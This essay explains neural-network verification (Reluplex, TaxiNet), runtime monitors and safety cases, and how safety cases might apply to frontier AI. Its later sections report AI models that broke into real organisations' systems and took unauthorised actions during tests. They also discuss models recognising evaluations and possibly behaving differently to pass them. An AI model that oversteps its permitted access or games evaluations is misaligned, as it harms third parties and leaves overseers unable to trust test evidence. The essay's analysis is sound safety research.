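DeepSafe repeatedly divided about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advice into clusters of near neighbours until all the inputs in each cluster had the same advice. It then treated that advice as correct for every other point near the cluster's centre and used Reluplex to search for exceptions. On one ACAS Xu network, the team checked the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 completely safe, ruled out some of the wrong answers for nine more, timed out on three and found counterexamples in six.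 The published counts leave four clusters unexplained. When the network's developers narrowed the search to realistic situations, counterexamples remained in four clusters. The developers accepted these as genuine errors but thought them borderline and not very important. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) later reported 125 regions that were completely safe and 52 that were safe against particular wrong answers.

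The regions verified in the 2017 experiment are smaller than their radii suggest. DeepSafe formed its clusters using straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot handle, so the proofs used the sum of the absolute differences along each input. With five inputs, a region defined this way fills only about 5% of the straight-line-distance ball with the same radius. DeepSafe also relies on representative data. If the data and the network contain the same mistake, it will prove a wrong answer "safe".

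The method did much worse on images. On a network with 784 inputs that classified handwritten digits, Reluplex found counterexamples in each of the ten densest clusters.

### From the network to the aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, estimates an aircraft's position from camera images so that a controller can keep it on the centreline of a taxiway. Each image consists of 216,000 numbers (360 × 200 pixels in three colours). Instead of the ReLU, parts of the network use a curved function that Reluplex does not support.

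Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Huafeng Yu of Boeing had proposed in 2018 using assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems. This means proving that a component behaves as required whenever its surroundings meet stated assumptions, and then combining such results. For a self-driving car, one proof might show that the car stops within three seconds if the network classifies the light as red. A second, harder proof would show that the network classifies the light as red whenever it is red.

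For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. The team came from Ames, Carnegie Mellon, the University of York and Boeing. Their analysis had four steps:

1. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors. In 7,035 of the images the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. The network got 67.5% of these right, reported a turn to the left in 30.4% and a turn to the right in 2.1%.
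2. They divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three, and wrote rules for how the controller responds to each estimate and how the aircraft then moves.
3. They combined the error rates and the rules into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.
4. They used PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, to calculate how likely the aircraft was to go more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

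The published charts show these probabilities without exact figures, but the model's rules are printed in full, so anyone can work out short runs by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead has a 39% chance of making an unnecessary turn at the first step, but it usually recovers. To leave the taxiway within three steps, it would typically have to turn right by mistake (probability 0.266), fail to correct this at the next step (0.199) and fail again (0.172). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.9%.

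The team also tested a runtime monitor that rejected an image when the network's internal activity matched patterns associated with large errors on other images. After each rejection the system took another picture, and it stopped after ten rejections in a row. The monitor rejected 18% of the images, and by the same calculation it cuts the three-step risk to about 0.4%.

These numbers are only as accurate as the error rates. The analysis assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. The chain also treats the error at each step as independent, so one bad reading does not make the next more likely. Evidence from another study of TaxiNet suggests that this independence is unrealistic.

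In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to look for failures. They varied the time of day, the weather and the starting position, and required the aircraft to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. These rates can't be compared with the Markov chain's, because many runs began well off the centreline. The researchers worked at Boeing and two University of California campuses, and one of them, Sanjit Seshia, later co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI".

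The causes of the failures are more informative than the rates. TaxiNet did badly in early morning light, at a crossing with another runway, and on clear afternoons when the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture. A shadow stays in view from one image to the next, so errors come in long streaks, and a chain that treats them as independent could badly underestimate the danger. When the team gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failure disappeared. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. With a version trained on more evenly spread conditions, the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, though that version still failed at the crossing. Testing cannot rule out further causes, but the engineers learned from it what to fix.

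*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) worked backwards from the safety requirement instead of using error rates. It modelled only the controller and the aircraft, and let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm then removed every sequence of estimates that could lead to an unsafe state. The remaining sequences formed the weakest assumption, which permits every network that would keep the aircraft safe and no others.

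This assumption tolerates harmless mistakes. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing further right. With three zones for position and three for heading, the network can give nine answers, and three of them are acceptable because each makes the controller turn left. The assumptions were also small. With nine possible answers, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 303 possible answers, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

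The team considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, so they proposed using the assumption as a runtime monitor. The monitor has to be stricter than the full assumption because it can check only the network's estimates, not the aircraft's true position. The team used PRISM to confirm that the monitored system never became unsafe. But the probability of violating the assumption approached 1 as the aircraft taxied longer, even with a more accurate version of the network. The guarantee therefore depends on a safe response to each alarm, such as stopping, which is possible on a taxiway but not in flight.

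### Size and specification

In 2026, methods of this kind were still far from covering the large AI models in general use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification of such models faces severe problems of scale and specification. Smaller networks are easier to verify. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes, where engineers applied verification to the networks that interpret its sonar images. The report still calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

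Verification is hard to scale partly because there are so many cases. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also multiply internal values together and use curved functions, so splitting into cases does not reduce them to linear pieces. A verifier has to use approximate bounds, like the loose one in the small example, and these tend to get looser with every layer.

There is also a theoretical obstacle. Katz and colleagues proved that ReLU verification is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network and a property. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Computer scientists used to argue that the worst cases of verification must also need exponential time, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture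 that 3-SAT needs exponential time. That argument failed in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. ReLU verification is still NP-complete, and the refutation does not provide a practical verifier, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow, and translating a network into 3-SAT makes the problem much larger.

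Verification requires a precise statement of what to prove, which no amount of computing power can supply. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table gave the right answer for any encounter. For TaxiNet, the requirement on the estimates is exact, but nobody can define mathematically which of the possible images show a taxiway from three metres left of the centreline, in any weather and with any shadow. Researchers often check robustness instead, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. This check needs no definition of a correct answer, but a network can pass it and still be wrong, for example by replying "clear of conflict" to every input.

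Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend verifying the system around a large model rather than the model itself. In their design, a monitor watches the learned controller and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. This suits vehicles and robots, because engineers can often specify a safe fallback for them. A safe fallback is less clear for a language model answering a medical question, since refusing to answer can also do harm.

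## Can a general-purpose AI model have a safety case like an aircraft's?

A monitor and a safe fallback can reduce the danger from a large model, but somebody still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. Many industries base that decision on a safety case, which sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions, known as its operating context. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, used an autonomous taxiing aircraft as their example. Its safety case has four parts:

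- The main claim is that the risk of running off the side of the runway stays below an agreed target.
- The argument breaks this into smaller claims: a monitor notices faults, backup systems take over, and emergency brakes stop the aircraft if it strays anyway.
- The evidence for the smaller claims includes flight tests of the backup.
- The operating context is a wet runway at dusk, with poor visibility, no crosswind and a speed of 25 knots.

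Safety cases developed mainly in British industry. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace them to a 1970s government committee, which observed that detailed safety rules had not made workplaces safe. The rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and they were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. According to Denney's *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended safety cases for offshore installations in 1990, and the Ministry of Defence adopted them in 2004.

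### What Ames added

Writing a safety case by hand is slow and expensive. AdvoCATE, a tool built at Ames to help, displays a case as a diagram of linked claims and can fill in parts automatically. Denney, Pai and Pohl described the process in *AdvoCATE* (2012). An engineer marks a claim about software for proof. A separate tool, AutoCert, generates the proof obligations and passes them to theorem provers, much as in the Ames method of 2006. AdvoCATE then turns the results into smaller claims, with the proofs as evidence, and attaches them below the original claim. The team was using AdvoCATE on Swift, an unmanned aircraft under development at Ames.

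AdvoCATE also calculates coverage, the fraction of claims that end in evidence. A case with poor evidence for every claim would still score 100%. The developers acknowledged that such figures do not amount to an assessment.

*Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2011) proposed a way to calculate how confident a reviewer should be in the evidence. One claim in its example was that an autopilot correctly computes the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This claim could be wrong because engineers had specified the wrong formula or because the proof of the program was flawed. The method assigns each source of doubt a confidence between 0 and 1, using data where they exist and expert judgement elsewhere. It then combines these values in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities.

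In the example, confidence in the computation centres on the average of confidence in the proof and confidence in the specification, but the computation is right only if both are right. With a proof at 0.9 and a specification at 0.1, the average is 0.5, or "medium" on the method's scale, although the program almost certainly implements the wrong formula. If the two were independent, the correct value would be their product, 0.09.

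Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley centre examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence. Only two came with any empirical assessment, and they found cases where nine, including the Ames method, gave implausible results. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

### Updating the case in operation

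Denney and Pai's 2024 method relies more on counting. It estimates how reliable each protection is and revises the estimate as the aircraft operates. They illustrated it with made-up figures for the backup that disengages the camera network when its position estimates go wrong:

1. The backup works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so the initial estimate of its reliability is 24/32 = 0.75.
2. The engineers set a warning threshold of two failures in ten taxi operations.
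3. To get more aircraft through, the operators let the backup wait longer before it acts. By the original requirement, it then fails four times in ten operations, which breaches the threshold.
4. Adding the new results to the old gives (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 30/42, or about 0.71.
5. The engineers put this into a model of the whole system, along with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about one and a half times as high.

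That increase leaves the aircraft in the same risk category. If the operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original figure and too high for the agreed target. This could happen without an accident to warn the operators. Denney and Pai call such a gradual loss of safety margins practical drift.

The calculation assumes that the flight tests represent real operation. This is doubtful in the example because the operators changed the backup after the tests. The backup's success rate since the change is 60%, but the 32 older results raise the estimate to 71%.

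Confidence can also change while an aircraft is moving. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a statistical model of a camera-based taxiing system similar to TaxiNet. The model calculates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline, now and over the next two seconds. In one simulated test this was about 95%. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the safety claim counts as false. The system continues, slows down or stops depending on these results.

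The statistical model was most useful where the camera network did worst. In overcast conditions at 12:15 pm, one version of the network detected only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. The statistical model detected 99%, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was inside the limit. These results came from simulations, and the engineers chose the 30% threshold by judgement, to avoid both accidents and needless stops.

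Asaadi and colleagues kept the written argument out of this loop. They thought engineers should revise it between missions, because its purpose is to convince people. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) noted another objection to frequent revision: if experience forces a change in the argument, the argument was already invalid when someone approved the system.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

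In 2024, AI safety researchers began to work out what a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could look like. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the AI could not cause a catastrophe given the measures that restrict it.
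- Trustworthiness: the AI could do great harm but behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the AI to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues cited none of the Ames assurance researchers. The nearest link is Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, who co-wrote the 2011 Ames paper. They cited a different paper of his, on what healthcare could learn from safety cases elsewhere. They did borrow from aerospace, reproducing a risk table from the International Civil Aviation Organization and citing a 2001 paper on Space Shuttle software for combining probabilities across a case.

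Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, do cite the 2011 Ames paper. It appears in a footnote as one of four works that model uncertainty more explicitly, and they do not apply its method. They divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, which correspond closely to the parts of the aircraft case. To show the format, they sketched a case for an imaginary model:

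| Part | Example in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model with a trillion parameters, available to anyone with a free online account |
| Objectives | The probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year |
| Arguments | The model lacks the capabilities it would need to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Tests of dangerous capabilities, expert judgements about where to set the limits, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave |

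When Buhl and colleagues wrote, four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had published safety frameworks. These are company-wide policies for managing risk, whereas a safety case is an argument that one particular system is safe. Buhl and colleagues thought the reports developers publish with new models arguably already contained inability arguments, though not set out as a safety case.

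### Context and configuration

The aircraft's operating context can be described in one sentence, whereas a model on general release can receive almost any request from almost anyone. Buhl and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model individually, and suggested that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead.

Even a narrow context can be described incorrectly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests in another company's environment and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic explained in September that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Any argument that the tests were safe because Claude was isolated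 would have failed, just as a valid proof does not establish its conclusion when its assumptions φ are false.

Finding out how often this had happened was also hard. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. The company later searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. An accurate description of the context would not have been enough by itself either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

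A safety case also assumes that the system has not changed since it was assessed. Aircraft do not fully satisfy this either, because of practical drift, but the operator makes those changes and can record them. Outsiders can change what a general-purpose model does without touching its weights, for example by finding a prompt that defeats its safeguards or writing software that helps it carry out longer tasks.

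The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues deals with this by including a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. The developer must write a new case once the buffer is used up. This resembles the warning thresholds at Ames, except that the developer has to forecast what other people will invent. The buffer works only while the developer controls the weights, because once anyone can download them, nobody can withdraw the model when the case expires.

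### Tests that a model can recognise

The backup's record of 24 successes in 32 tests is evidence about later flights partly because the backup cannot recognise a test and behave differently. Buhl and colleagues warned that the same may not be true of AI systems, which could change their behaviour to pass an evaluation.

The concern has since become more pressing. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quoted OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This weakens the evidence from tests, although it does not prove that the model behaved better because it knew. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent tests without a harmful action. Ordinarily this would give 95% confidence that it acts harmfully in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations, since 0.997^1000 is about 5%. If the model can recognise the tests,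 the result applies only to situations in which it knows it is being tested, and another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not change that.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake of treating real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. The four cases are therefore evidence of recklessness rather than of a strategy to pass tests.

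Buhl and colleagues suggested that safety cases may increasingly need evidence from inside a model or from its training, which would depend less on how the model behaves when watched. In 2024, developers did not understand their own models well enough to provide such evidence.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Some failures are too rare to measure, even in a system that cannot recognise a test. A common target in civil aviation is that a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate of 10^-9 an hour. Suppose engineers tried to demonstrate this simply by running a system and waiting. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence that r is below 10^-9, a system with exactly that rate must have at most a 5% chance of getting through the trial without a failure:

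e^(−T/10^9) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 10^9 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours.

This is about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and a single failure would mean starting again with a longer trial.

Aviation engineers achieve very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If three independent units each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Copies of a program share the same faults, as Ariane 5 showed, so regulators rely largely on standards for how companies develop and check software. Neither approach transfers easily to general-purpose AI. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one will often defeat the others. Developers also cannot yet infer how a model will behave from the way they trained it.

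The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets an objective of less than one chance in ten million per year, which would take 30 million years to demonstrate by waiting. Running a million copies would not shorten this, because the objective covers the harm done by all of them together. An inability argument avoids the wait by relying on tests of whether the model can carry out the steps a catastrophe would require. This may be convincing for a weak model, but any figure such as one in ten million then comes from judgement rather than measurement.

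Denney and Pai acknowledge legitimate concerns about putting numbers on such rare events. Partly for this reason, they also report relative risk, such as the one-and-a-half-fold increase in their example. Relative risk might be more useful for AI too. Developers could estimate whether a new model is riskier than the last one without knowing the absolute risk of either, although the comparison would not show whether the last one was safe enough.

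### Who checks the case?

Some safety engineers think that safety cases create false confidence even for ordinary machines. Clymer and colleagues summarise a 2011 argument by Nancy Leveson of MIT that a case often leaves out important dangers, and that the people assessing it may not notice what is missing. They note a similar concern in Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss over Afghanistan of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which had a safety case. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that assessors would concentrate on how a system might fail.

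Buhl and colleagues reply that a safety case needs a capable and independent reviewer, because errors and confirmation bias can otherwise badly distort it. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, and that evaluators decide after considering both. These are sensible responses to Leveson, but there is little evidence that they are sufficient. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies show whether safety cases work at all, although most practitioners believe they do.

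Outside review of AI companies has already been useful. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. METR has also agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. METR has no power to keep a model off the market.

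Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may hire their first auditors before anyone has settled what they should check against. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must meet standards the FAA has already set, and its new airliner cannot carry paying passengers until the FAA certifies it.
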